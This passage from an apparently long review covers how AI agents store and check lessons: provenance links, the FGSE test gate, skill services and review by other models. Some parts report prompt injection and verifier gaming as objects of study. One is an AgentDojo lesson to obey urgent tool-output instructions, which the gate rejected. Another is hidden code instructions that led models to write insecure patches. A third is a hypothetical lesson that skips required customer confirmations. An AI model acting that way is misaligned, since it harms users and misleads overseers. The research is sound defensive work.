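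Models also fail to use good feedback. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label 842 revisions, and it judged that 22 percent addressed none of the points in the feedback. In the programming tasks, 48 percent of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were exact copies of the code that had just failed.

Two smaller results differ on whether more detailed feedback helps. In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025), the small model Granite 3.3B solved more problems with several lines of feedback than with one. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), replacing a generic warning with a specific explanation helped Qwen-3-8B slightly and made MiniMax-M2.1 substantially worse. The agent's own model wrote those explanations, so they were longer but contained no new observation. The second result is therefore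 a reason for caution about added commentary more than about added tool output.

### What a tool result leaves open

A tool result can prove that a step failed, but whatever writes the reflection still has to infer why. If an agent tries to put a mug in the coffee machine and the tool returns "Nothing happens", the agent may be standing in the wrong place, may not be holding the mug, or may have phrased the command badly. A parser can copy that message perfectly without identifying which of these caused the failure.

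Models are worse at inferring what went wrong than at noticing the failure. In *CRITICTOOL*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first steps of a task and the tool's response to the latest call. That call sometimes contained a mistake, and the models had to say whether it did and what kind it was, such as the wrong tool or a wrong parameter value. GPT-4o scored 79 percent on detecting mistakes and 70 percent on identifying the kind. Claude 3.5 scored 82 and 56 percent, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 86 and 53 percent. These models are old, and GPT-4o generated many of the mistakes, so the gap may be different today. The models also chose from a few categories, which is easier than diagnosing a failure from scratch.

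A tool can also miss a failure. Ray and Goyal gave Qwen 15 HumanEval problems and had their program run one visible test for each. All 15 first answers passed, but one failed the full set of hidden tests. The program had found no error in that answer, so it had no feedback that could help fix it. A reflection on that attempt would have wrongly treated it as a success, as happened with Reflexion on MBPP.

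### Keeping the evidence with the lesson

Since the explanation may be wrong, it helps to keep the record it came from. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) argues that every lesson should link back to its trajectory and outcome, because otherwise nobody can debug bad guidance. The link lets a later reader check the lesson, though it doesn't make the lesson correct.

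In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) had the agent itself check lessons against the runs they came from. In their system, WikiTrace, a model reads each past run with its success or failure label, then writes at most three lessons and a summary of why the run went as it did. Each lesson links to the summary and the unedited trajectory. During a new task, the agent sees all the lessons and is told to open the source when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run. In one of their ALFWorld examples, ExpeL had produced a lesson that a lamp task was finished once the object lay beside the lit lamp. The run behind the lesson contradicted it, but an agent that saw only the lesson followed it and failed.

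Across eight sets of tasks, agents scored 79.5 on average without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the lessons and their sources. The sources also made memory less harmful. Agents failed 6.5 percent of the tasks they usually solved without memory when they had only the lessons, and 4.5 percent when they also had the sources.

Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence, but runs in which the agent never opened a source also beat the runs with lessons alone. Some of the gain must come from something else, perhaps the instruction to treat lessons with caution. Half the average gain comes from two sets of Minecraft crafting tasks where scores varied widely between trials.

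An old trajectory cannot show what has changed since, or what the agent never looked at. *Grounding Agent Memory* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the memory writer make new observations. After each task, a separate session of the same model reads the trajectory and the grade and proposes a lesson. It then checks the doubtful parts with read-only tools, for instance by querying a database to see whether a column still exists, before it saves, narrows or drops the lesson. It doesn't try the lesson out on a new task.

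The test used 40 database questions, and the database's structure changed without notice after the twentieth. Agents answered 39 percent correctly without memory, 70 percent with unchecked memory and 73 percent with checked memory. With five runs of each, the 95 percent intervals were plus or minus 16 points for unchecked memory and 5 for checked memory, too wide to show that checking raised the average. Results varied less from run to run with checking, and agents needed 4.7 queries per question instead of 5.6. The reported cost of running these agents excludes the checks.

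### Copilot's checks against source code

GitHub uses a similar idea in Copilot, its coding assistant. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) explains that an agent can save a memory whenever it discovers something likely to matter later. Each memory contains a fact, a reason for keeping it and citations to specific lines of code. One example records that the API version must match in three files and cites the line in each file where the version appears.

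The agent checks a memory when it reads it, not when it saves it. It is instructed to open the cited lines in the current code before relying on the fact. If the code contradicts the memory or the lines no longer exist, the agent should save a corrected version. If the code still supports the memory and the memory is useful, the agent saves it again with a new date. GitHub considered cleaning up the store in the background instead, but judged that this would add engineering complexity and model costs, and that the system would still have to reconcile changes when an agent read a memory. In its announcement of the public preview, GitHub (2026) adds that memories expire after 28 days and that repository owners can review and delete them.

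To test the check, GitHub planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents consistently noticed the contradictions and corrected the memories, but doesn't say how many cases it tested. A false memory with plausible citations would be harder to catch. In the API example, an agent can confirm from the cited lines that the three versions match today, but not that they have to match. An agent that inferred a rule from a coincidence could cite real code for it, and the check would pass.

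GitHub also ran controlled comparisons with its users. Developers merged 90 percent of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83 percent when it didn't. For code review, 77 percent of the feedback on Copilot's comments was positive with memory and 75 percent without. GitHub ran these tests on its own product and doesn't give the sample sizes. The tests also can't show how much of the benefit comes from checking the citations, because they only compare memory with no memory.

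## Testing a lesson on new cases before it is stored

A memory can cite its source correctly and still be bad advice, because the source records only what happened once. To find out whether the advice works elsewhere, someone has to try it. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose a memory gate that automatically tests a lesson before storing it. They call it Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE) because some of its test cases are meant to make the lesson fail.

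In a pilot study, the researchers stored lessons without testing them first and measured the effect on four groups of tasks: the original task, similar tasks, tasks that only looked similar, and tasks the agent had already solved. Many lessons improved results on the similar tasks but worsened them on the tasks that only looked similar, and broadly worded lessons did the most harm. Keeping only the lessons that improved the original task did not stop errors from accumulating. Narrowing the scope of some harmful lessons made them safe and kept them useful.

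### Turning a lesson into a hypothesis

After each task, a model proposes up to three lessons. It writes each one as a hypothesis with four parts:

- The precondition states when the lesson applies. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a round-trip flight and gives the origin, destination and dates.
- The behaviour change states what the agent should do differently, here selecting the round-trip option and filling in both dates before searching.
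- The expected effect is a result that a program can observe, here a search that contains both dates and the round-trip setting.
- The verifier is the program that scores the task, here a check of the booking database.

The gate then works as follows:

1. The program adds the lesson to the agent temporarily. A small language model or a fixed rule scores how well the precondition fits the current situation, and the lesson takes effect at a score of 0.5 or higher.
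2. The program assembles 40 test cases. The lesson should help on 8 target cases. Another 16 falsification cases test whether its scope is too broad, and 16 regression cases are tasks the agent already solves.
3. The agent attempts every case with and without the lesson, and the verifier scores each attempt from 0 to 1.
4. The program compares the scores and stores, narrows or rejects the lesson.
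5. If the program stores the lesson, it keeps track of how often the expected effect fails to appear in later use. It stops retrieving the lesson when this running rate exceeds 10 percent.

The cases come from solved tasks, altered versions of the original task, and new tasks written by a language model. The cases meant to falsify a lesson include situations that barely meet or barely miss its precondition, decoys that resemble the target cases but need different behaviour, and more tasks that the agent already solves. The program picks the cases it estimates are most likely to expose a fault. With only eight cases per lesson, this method caught about twice as many bad lessons as random selection.

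In the airline example, the system would refuse the travel certificate in the target cases too, so the advice to reorder the steps and retry would not help. The gate would reject that advice even if nobody knew why the payment had failed. The overly broad lesson "Never pay with a travel certificate" would help with reservation changes, because the agent would use a permitted payment method instead, but it would fail on new bookings if the airline accepts certificates for those.

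### The commit rule

For each case x, Δ(x) is the score with the lesson minus the score without it. Tang and colleagues calculate three statistics:

G = average of Δ(x) over the target cases

P = share of falsification cases where Δ(x) < −ε or the expected effect is missing

D = average of max(0, −Δ(x)) over the regression cases

G measures how much the lesson helps, P how often it fails outside its proper scope, and D how much it damages existing abilities. In D, an improvement on one task can't cancel out a loss on another. The tolerance ε is zero by default, so any drop in score counts as a failure. The gate stores the lesson if

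G ≥ 0.03, P ≤ 0.05 and D ≤ 0.01.

Taken literally, the formula for P would count a one-way booking as a failure of the round-trip lesson, because the booking correctly has no return date. The program presumably checks for the expected effect only when the precondition holds, although the formula omits this condition.

If a lesson raises the target score enough but fails another test, the program looks for a narrower precondition that separates the failures from the successes. It can narrow each lesson only once and must then retest it on a new set of cases. One lesson was to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". It raised the target score by 10.4 points but failed 3 of 16 falsification cases, for instance by editing an event when the user wanted a second one. The program limited the lesson to requests to change the time of a single matching event. The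 gain fell to 7.6 points, but the lesson failed no falsification cases, and the gate stored it.

Another lesson, from the security benchmark AgentDojo, was to obey urgent instructions in tool output without checking them against the user's request. It improved several target cases but failed 5 of 16 falsification cases, some of which contained malicious instructions. The program could not find a narrower precondition that separated these failures from the successes, so it rejected the lesson.

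### How much sixteen cases can show

With 16 falsification cases, one failure is 6.25 percent, which is already over the 5 percent limit. In practice, a lesson must therefore pass all 16. But a perfect result is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a lesson has a true failure rate p, the chance that it passes n independent cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A lesson that fails in about 17 percent of cases still has a 5 percent chance of passing 16 cases without a failure. Passing all 16 therefore rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 17 percent. To rule out rates above 5 percent, a lesson would have to pass 59 cases without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

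| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 16 cases | Chance of passing all 59 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 55% |
| 2% | 72% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 5% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.2% |

If the gate requires a perfect result, longer tests therefore also reject more good lessons. Allowing one or two failures in 59 cases would reject fewer of them, but the test would then need more than 59 cases to give the same assurance.

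Tang and colleagues prove that a stricter version of their gate would, with high probability, keep a lesson's true failure rate within the limits. That version adds a safety margin for small samples, but their experiments don't use it. With eight target cases, the margin on the gain alone would be about 2.5 at 95 percent confidence. The largest possible gain is 1, so the stricter gate could never store anything. By their formula for falsification cases, even a single candidate would need about 158 cases without a failure to meet the 5 percent limit. The proof also covers only cases like those the program generates, and the agent may meet different ones in use.

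Randomness in the agent's behaviour can make the test pass a useless lesson or reject a harmless one. Suppose a lesson has no effect, and the agent solves each target case half the time. With one run per case in each condition, the runs with the lesson still have a 40 percent chance of at least one more success than the runs without it, which is enough to clear the gain threshold. The other two tests would probably stop such a lesson, but they also stop harmless ones. If the agent solves each falsification case 95 percent of the time regardless of the lesson, the chance that at least one case will go worse with the lesson by luck is 54 percent, and one such case is enough to reject it.

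Tang and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging repeated runs and, where the environment allows, using the same random seed with and without the lesson. Averaging alone doesn't help with the zero tolerance, since even a tiny drop in the average counts as a failure. With a higher tolerance, lessons wouldn't fail because of small random drops, but lessons that do slight harm would also pass.

Repeated runs may also explain why the stored lessons in one analysis failed an average of 1.28 percent of falsification cases, although a lesson that fails even one of 16 should not be stored. If the researchers ran each case three times and counted every run separately, a lesson with two failures in 48 runs would have a failure rate of 4.2 percent and would pass. However, their formula counts whole cases, and they don't explain the 1.28 percent figure. The round-trip lesson's regression damage of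 0.6 percent also suggests repeated runs. Losing one of 16 pass/fail tasks in a single run would give 6.25 percent, while one failure in ten runs of one task would give 0.625 percent.

### What the test costs

Running 40 cases with and without the lesson takes 80 runs per candidate. If one attempt at a task produces three candidates, testing them may take 240 runs. Retesting a lesson after narrowing it adds another 80, and running every case three times triples the total. Some cases may be quick, but an agent that browses websites or handles a customer's request can take many steps in each run.

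The published call counts are hard to reconcile with this. Tang and colleagues report about 555,000 model calls and 841,000 verifier calls for all their experiments. An agent usually needs several model calls to complete a run, and a verifier often scores only the final result, so model calls should outnumber verifier calls. The totals could be right if the program called several verifiers in each run. The researchers also write that the best settings typically needed 20 to 40 verifier calls per candidate, fewer than the 80 runs of the default test.

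An organisation could save money by testing only lessons it expects to use often, or by stopping a test at the first clear failure. A lesson about one customer's unusual request may never be used often enough to justify 80 runs.

### Which parts of the gate matter

The researchers removed or replaced one part at a time to see what each contributes. The table gives success rates on WebArena's web tasks and AppWorld's app tasks. A stored lesson counts as harmful if it makes the agent do worse on held-out tasks.

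| Version of the gate | WebArena | AppWorld | Harmful lessons among those stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gate | 39.8% | 78.8% | 3.6% |
| No falsification cases | 37.4% | 75.8% | 10.6% |
| No target cases | 36.8% | 74.9% | 8.2% |
| No regression cases | 38.2% | 76.9% | 8.1% |
| No narrowing | 37.1% | 75.4% | 4.4% |
| No monitoring after storage | 39.0% | 77.2% | 6.5% |
| Free-form lessons | 35.6% | 72.9% | 11.3% |
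| Language-model judge instead of verifiers | 36.7% | 74.1% | 9.4% |

Without falsification cases, the share of harmful lessons nearly tripled. This increase may overstate how much those cases contribute because, according to an appendix, the version without them stored every lesson that improved its original task. If so, that version also lacked the target and regression tests.

Free-form lessons gave the worst results. A lesson without a stated precondition is harder to test and narrow, and the agent may also struggle to judge when to use it. The experiment does not separate these effects.

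The language-model judge was better at keeping out harmful lessons than the version without falsification cases, but the agent solved fewer tasks with the judge, possibly because it also misjudged which lessons were useful. Tang and colleagues don't say which model they used as the judge or what it read, so a better judge might close some of the gap. The result still favours running the cases when a reliable verifier is available. Running a case about certificate payments shows whether the system accepts the payment, while a model that reads the lesson has to predict whether it will work.

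The differences in task success are small. The regression cases changed the success rate by 1.6 points on WebArena and 1.9 on AppWorld. The margins of error for the full gate are 1.2 and 1.7 points, and the researchers give none for the altered versions, so the effect of the regression cases on task success is uncertain.

In the analysis that produced the 1.28 percent figure, the gate stored 104 of 380 candidates. It rejected another 101 that met the gain threshold but failed an average of 22.8 percent of falsification cases. A gate based only on gains would have stored these too. The low failure rate of the stored lessons is not independent evidence that they are good, because the gate selected them for low failure rates on the same cases. The harmful share in the table is better evidence because it comes from held-out tasks. If that share also refers to about 104 stored lessons, 3.6 percent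 is only about four lessons.

The researchers don't report gate recall, and some of the rejected lessons may have failed by bad luck. A plot compares different gates with a baseline that keeps lessons at random, but the paper gives no exact results for that baseline.

### Unclear baselines and domain results

FGSE scored higher than every competing system on WebArena and AppWorld. Tang and colleagues write that controlled comparisons used the same underlying model, but their main table combines results from GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1. Most rows cite earlier papers, and it's unclear which scores the researchers took from those papers and which they measured themselves. In a second table, an agent labelled only "Tool-Calling" has a harmful-lesson rate of 16.9 percent, but the researchers don't explain what lessons it stored.

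Comparing results from the same model helps a little. With DeepSeek-V3.1, FGSE scored 39.8 percent on WebArena, against 26.4 for the best competing system, and 78.8 percent on AppWorld, against 68.2. But every altered version of FGSE also beat that system, including the one with free-form lessons, so most of the lead must come from something other than the part of the gate each version lacked, such as the way the agent itself works. With GPT-4o, FGSE's lead on WebArena was much smaller, at 39.2 percent against 36.7.

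The results by domain are also hard to interpret. The overall rate of harmful lessons is 3.6 percent, but a table of 14 benchmarks gives rates from 1.9 percent on GSM8K to 13.1 percent on LoCoMo, which tests memory of long conversations, with a simple average of 7.4 percent. In 11 of the 14 benchmarks, lessons failed more than 5 percent of falsification cases, which the gate should not allow. The table may cover lessons before the gate filtered them, or it may report results on new cases. The paper doesn't say which, although it defines the harmful rate as a share of stored lessons.

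If these lessons passed the gate, the headline figure badly understates the risk for some kinds of task. Either way, the rates are lowest for mathematics and short programming problems, where a verifier can compare an answer or run unit tests. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to these cleaner verifiers.

### Skills from verified runs

A gate that runs its candidates needs an environment where mistakes do no damage. Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by Doing*, describe a commercial service that avoids this requirement by never running them. The service, Zep Agent Skills, comes from their own company, Zep AI. Testing each candidate would require an isolated copy of every customer's software and access to its tools, which they consider impractical. The service instead relies on proof that the original run succeeded:

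1. The agent's software records each attempt, its outcome and who checked the outcome. The service treats an agent's own report of success as weak evidence. A result from an approved tool, person or external system counts as strong evidence.
2. A model called the Reflector drafts a skill and cites recorded events for each claim. Only runs with strong evidence of success can support its steps. Failed runs can show only what might go wrong.
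3. Ordinary code checks that the cited events exist. A second model role, the Curator, then judges whether they support the claims.
4. Scanners look for private data and for instructions that came from tool output. By default, the service then makes the skill available without human approval.
5. Verified results from later use raise or lower the skill's position in search results.

The last step uses a search weight w, which is multiplied by how well the skill's text matches the search:

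w = (k × n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t)

Here n is the number of separate successful attempts behind the skill, s is the number of successes in t verified uses, and k sets the weight of the starting value. If k were 4, for example, a skill based on one attempt would start at 0.5 and fall to 0.25 after four failed uses. The service therefore detects bad skills when agents fail with them on real tasks. Customers can require their own tests before a skill becomes available, which makes the process more like FGSE.

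Strong evidence that a run succeeded prevents an agent from learning a procedure from a failed run that it mistook for a success. But it doesn't show which steps were necessary or whether the procedure works on other tasks.

Chalef and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt tasks from three benchmarks and compiled skills from its successful runs. Three cheaper models then attempted the same tasks with and without these skills. Success rates were higher with the skills in all 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark, by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points.

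Most of the gain came from tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 had already solved. On a set of banking tasks, the cheaper models gained 17.0 points where Opus had succeeded in all four trials and 0.6 points where it had never succeeded. AppWorld tests scope more closely because each scenario has three variants. Scores rose by 5.9 to 22.2 points on tasks whose own successful run was cited in a skill. On the other variants of the same scenarios, scores changed by between −1.4 and 2.1 points, except for one model setting that gained 9.0. These results mainly show that a weaker model can repeat what a stronger one has done.

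Skills did transfer in a smaller experiment on ALFWorld. Qwen3-8B played games in rooms that were new to it, using skills from its own earlier runs. Its success rate rose from 42.8 to 75.4 percent when the prompt contained the same worked example for every type of task, and from 74.6 to 82.8 percent when the example matched the task type.

In AppWorld, two variants of a scenario required conflicting rules, one for songs that the user had "liked and downloaded" and one for songs "liked or downloaded". The compiler merged the procedures and kept only one rule, and two model settings then did worse with skills than without them. Testing the merged skill on both variants would probably have exposed the mistake. No experiment has compared this service directly with a gate like FGSE, so it's unknown how many such errors the extra runs would catch.

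In *MUSE-Autoskill*, by Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), when an agent writes a skill that includes code and tests, the system runs the tests and registers the skill only if they pass. Skills without tests, including text-only skills, get weaker checks based on execution and the original run. The agent generates the tests along with the skill, so both can contain the same misunderstanding, as happened with Reflexion's unit tests on MBPP. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that passing these checks does not guarantee that a skill is correct.

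### Lessons that a verifier cannot judge

FGSE discards any case that its verifier can't score, so it can't test lessons about the tone of a letter or the choice of a research question unless someone first finds a way to measure quality. Tang and colleagues leave tasks with learned or approximate verifiers for future work. Monitoring lessons after storage has the same limitation, because it also requires some way to judge whether a later attempt went well.

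A verifier can also be consistent and wrong. The program requires stable scores, but a unit test that misses a bug will miss it every time. If a lesson led an agent to write more programs like the one that passed Ray and Goyal's visible test but failed the hidden tests, a gate that used only the visible test would not detect the harm. Adding more cases would not help if the same test scored them all.

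Some lessons exploit gaps in what the verifier measures. Suppose an airline requires agents to confirm every change with the customer, but the verifier checks only the final booking. A lesson that says to skip the confirmation would pass all the regression cases, and could raise the score if some conversations had been running out of time. In the AgentDojo example, the gate could reject the shortcut because the benchmark also checks for security violations. The same lesson might have passed if the verifier had measured only whether the agent finished the user's task.

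Poorly chosen test cases can hide errors even when the verifier is good. The same language model may write the lesson, decide where its precondition applies and generate some of the test cases. If it wrongly assumes that every airline treats certificates the same way, it may never generate a case where the rules differ. Cases taken from other users' tasks, or written by someone who knows the rules, would be less likely to reflect that assumption.

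## Review by a different model

A model other than the writer may not share the writer's false assumptions, and it can judge lessons that no program can score. One reading also costs far less than the 80 runs of FGSE's default test. But when developers replace a self-check with review by another model, they often make three changes at once:

- A fresh session removes the conversation in which the writer produced the lesson. The weights stay the same, and so do the priors.
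- A different model has other weights, and perhaps other training data and other priors.
- A stronger model makes fewer mistakes overall, whoever trained it.

In the airline example, a fresh session of the model that wrote the memory has no earlier explanation to stay consistent with, but it may still accept the one about step order. A different model may be less likely to accept it. A stronger model is more likely to connect the payment rule with the refusal. Giving the reviewer new information, such as the rule itself, could matter more than any of these changes.

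Any developer can open a fresh session, but a stronger model costs more, and none may exist if the model that wrote the memory is already the best available.

### Leniency toward a model's own output

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own output over that of others. Some of it may be justified, since a strong model's answers may be better. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) kept the output the same and changed only where it appeared in the conversation, to rule out differences in quality.

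In one test, models wrote patches for software bugs and rated each patch's correctness out of 10, and the project's own tests showed which patches worked. A model rated its patch in the same reply, in answer to a follow-up question, or in a new conversation where the user presented the patch. The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 after a follow-up question and 0.89 in the same reply. The scores differed mainly because models overrated faulty patches they had just written.

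In one setting, instructions hidden in the code had led models to write insecure patches. Models were five times as likely to approve these patches when the conversation presented them as their own work.

Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written a patch made little difference to its ratings. The averages typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. The bias seems to depend on the patch appearing in the model's own part of the conversation, so developers can largely avoid it by copying the work into a new session.

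Khullar and colleagues attribute the AUROC figures to Claude Sonnet 4 in the text, but the plot's caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rating the same code. If the figures compare those two raters, part of the gap comes from the change of model. The tasks were also much simpler than long agent runs, so the figures may not carry over to them.

Having a model review a lesson in the same conversation where it drafted it is therefore a particularly weak check. A fresh session is better, and *VeriHarness* (2026) lists reasons it can help even when the reviewer and the drafter have identical weights. The reviewer can compare several attempts, concentrate on a single claim, look up evidence for it, and follow checks that people wrote after earlier failures. For the airline lesson, it could look for an attempt in which the agent paid by card and the change went through.

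A fresh session helps less when the model's own beliefs are wrong. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had small models rate their own answers and kept only the highest-rated ones. On science questions from ARC-Challenge, 27.1 percent of Qwen-7B's answers were wrong in the top-rated 80 percent, and 12.1 percent were wrong in the top-rated half. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the error rate fell only from 39.5 to 35.1 percent. A lesson based on a mistaken belief is more like a wrong answer on TruthfulQA than one on ARC-Challenge.

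### Early tests of critics

Two benchmarks from early 2025 compared models' critiques of their own work with their critiques of other models' work. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind FGSE) judged each critique by the corrected answer that came with it, using eight sets of mathematics, science and general questions. After critiquing their own answers, five of six models scored 1.8 to 5.1 points lower on average than before. The sixth, an early reasoning model called o1-mini, improved by 3.3 points.

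The models also critiqued a prepared set of answers from other models, half of them correct. This raised accuracy from 50 percent to between 55.1 and 65.6 percent. The models' own answers started from a different level of accuracy, so these gains don't show that models critique others' answers better than their own. Four of the six models also scored lower after critiquing another model's answer than when they answered the same questions from scratch. GPT-4o, for example, scored 55.1 percent as a critic and 58.6 percent alone.

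Much of the damage came from critics changing correct answers to wrong ones, especially on specialist science questions. The gain for o1-mini may be inflated. Its first answers scored only 68.1 percent on ARC-Challenge, where the other models scored at least 86.7 percent, so some of its answers may have been right but badly formatted.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, collected 1,236 long solutions by reasoning models. Human annotators marked the sections that contained errors, and other models then tried to find them. The score, F1, combines precision P, the share of reported errors that are real, and recall R, the share of real errors that the critic reports:

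F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

These measures count error reports, whereas gate precision and gate recall count stored lessons. The best critic, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 of only 40.8 percent. All three reasoning models that He and colleagues compared were worse at finding errors in their own reasoning than in other models' reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 36 percent lower on its own. But each model critiqued different texts in the two cases, so its own errors may also have been harder for any reader to spot.

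### Similar models accept each other's mistakes

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested many more combinations. Using 37 open-weight models and nine benchmarks, they had models judge answers by themselves, by other models of the same family (such as Qwen3) and by models of other families. They measured the benefit as verifier gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

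In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 candidate lessons were correct, as were 42 of the 50 that the reviewer approved. Accuracy was therefore 84% among the approved lessons and 60% among all the candidates, so the gain would be 24 percentage points. Gain predicts how much accuracy would improve if the first model kept answering until the reviewer accepted an answer.

Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking those of models from other families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often the reviewer accepted wrong answers. This was also true of models from different families, so choosing a reviewer from another family does not alone guarantee a different view.

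Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2 percent for Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

Part of the pattern may come from a limit on how much accuracy can improve. If a model is right 95 percent of the time, no reviewer can add more than 5 percentage points. Strong models had little room to improve their own answers, but the average for other families also included weaker models with more room. This limit does not explain why strong models wrongly accepted more of the incorrect answers from their own family, although a strong model's remaining mistakes may be hard for any reviewer to catch.

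Models also gained more from review on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions. A reviewer can check a finished Sudoku grid without being able to solve it, but checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as stating it. A lesson about why an airline refused a payment is closer to a factual question, unless the reviewer also receives the airline's rule.

### Correlated errors

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same one 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if errors were random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure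 was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random errors.

Models from the same company agreed on more errors, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the developer. On HELM, a rise of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with 5.5 points more agreement on errors, while having the same developer went with 2.2 points more.

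Models may also choose the same wrong answer for reasons other than shared training. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models trained separately would agree more often than a third of the time. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise agreement, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as making the same error. This would happen most often with accurate models.

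A stronger model can still be the better reviewer, even if its errors are more correlated with the writer's, because it makes fewer of them. Suppose a writer gets 40 questions wrong. A weaker reviewer also gets 30 of them wrong and makes the same mistake as the writer on half of those, so it endorses 15 wrong answers. A stronger reviewer gets only 16 wrong and makes the same mistake on three quarters of those, so it endorses 12.

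Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This method overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the judge, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It underestimated models more accurate than the judge, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever the judge had made a mistake. In a memory gate, a reviewer weaker than the writer would therefore tend to reject some correct lessons on questions it would get wrong itself.

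### Song's experiment with planted errors

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared a fresh session of the writer with outside models of different strengths. The experiment had four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts, made up of ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts.
2. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each text, including a false fact, an internal contradiction and a missing part. This gave 150 errors.
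3. Reviewers listed the errors they found and where they found them. Song tested ten arrangements with three reviews per text, for a total of 900 sessions.
4. A program matched the findings to the planted errors by line number, keywords and type of error.

The table gives averages over sessions, so F1 does not follow exactly from the other two columns.

| Reviewer | Material | Precision | Recall | F1 |
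|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Text and original request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Text only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | Text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same session | Text and earlier conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text and original request | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
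| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text and original request | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | Text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude, second pass in the same session | Text, conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The best outside reviewer, GPT-5.4, scored 32.3, and Claude in a fresh session scored 28.6. The difference was not statistically significant, though that does not prove the two are equally good. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper lightweight model, scored 24.0 when given the same material as GPT-5.4, so an outside reviewer is not automatically better than a fresh session of Claude. The 8.3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini suggests that a reviewer's strength matters, but it would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

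Starting a fresh session raised Claude's score by only 1.5 points, which was not significant either. Khullar and colleagues found a much larger benefit, perhaps because Song asked for a list of errors rather than a rating. Claude's same-session reviews could also draw on the original request, while the fresh session in this comparison could not.

Only the second pass in the same session scored significantly lower than the fresh session. The prompt for that pass was to look again, especially at parts Claude had not mentioned before. If Song scored the second list alone, as the analysis of combined reviews suggests, the score would omit errors that Claude had already reported and did not repeat. The low score may therefore understate what a second pass adds.

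The averages don't show that the higher-scoring reviewer depended on the type of text. On code, Claude in a fresh session scored 40.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2. On tutorials, all six arrangements with an outside model scored higher than all four with Claude, and GPT-5.4 scored 42.1 against 24.5 for Claude in a fresh session. Song gives no margins of error for these results. All the reviewers had trouble noticing missing parts. Claude in a fresh session found 19 percent of them and GPT-5.4 found 21 percent, so reviewers may also miss it when a lesson leaves out an exception.

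### Combining two reviews

Two reviewers with similar scores can find different errors. In the first round of reviews, Claude in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, both reading only the text. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7 percent. Two Claude reviews together found 64, or 42.7 percent. The 14-point difference was significant, with a 95 percent interval of 6.7 to 22.0 points.

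But GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in a single review, as many as the two Claude reviews combined, so the mixed pair's advantage may come from the stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models. To check this, Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 texts where every session had succeeded. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76. The difference was not significant (interval −2.1 to 10.3 points).

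The results also varied between rounds. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three rounds, and the main comparison used the round with 56. With other combinations of rounds, mixed pairs found 44.7 to 56.7 percent of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0 to 42.7 percent. On an older public dataset of errors in model answers, a mixed pair did no better than two reviews by the same model.

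Song, the only author, discloses other problems:

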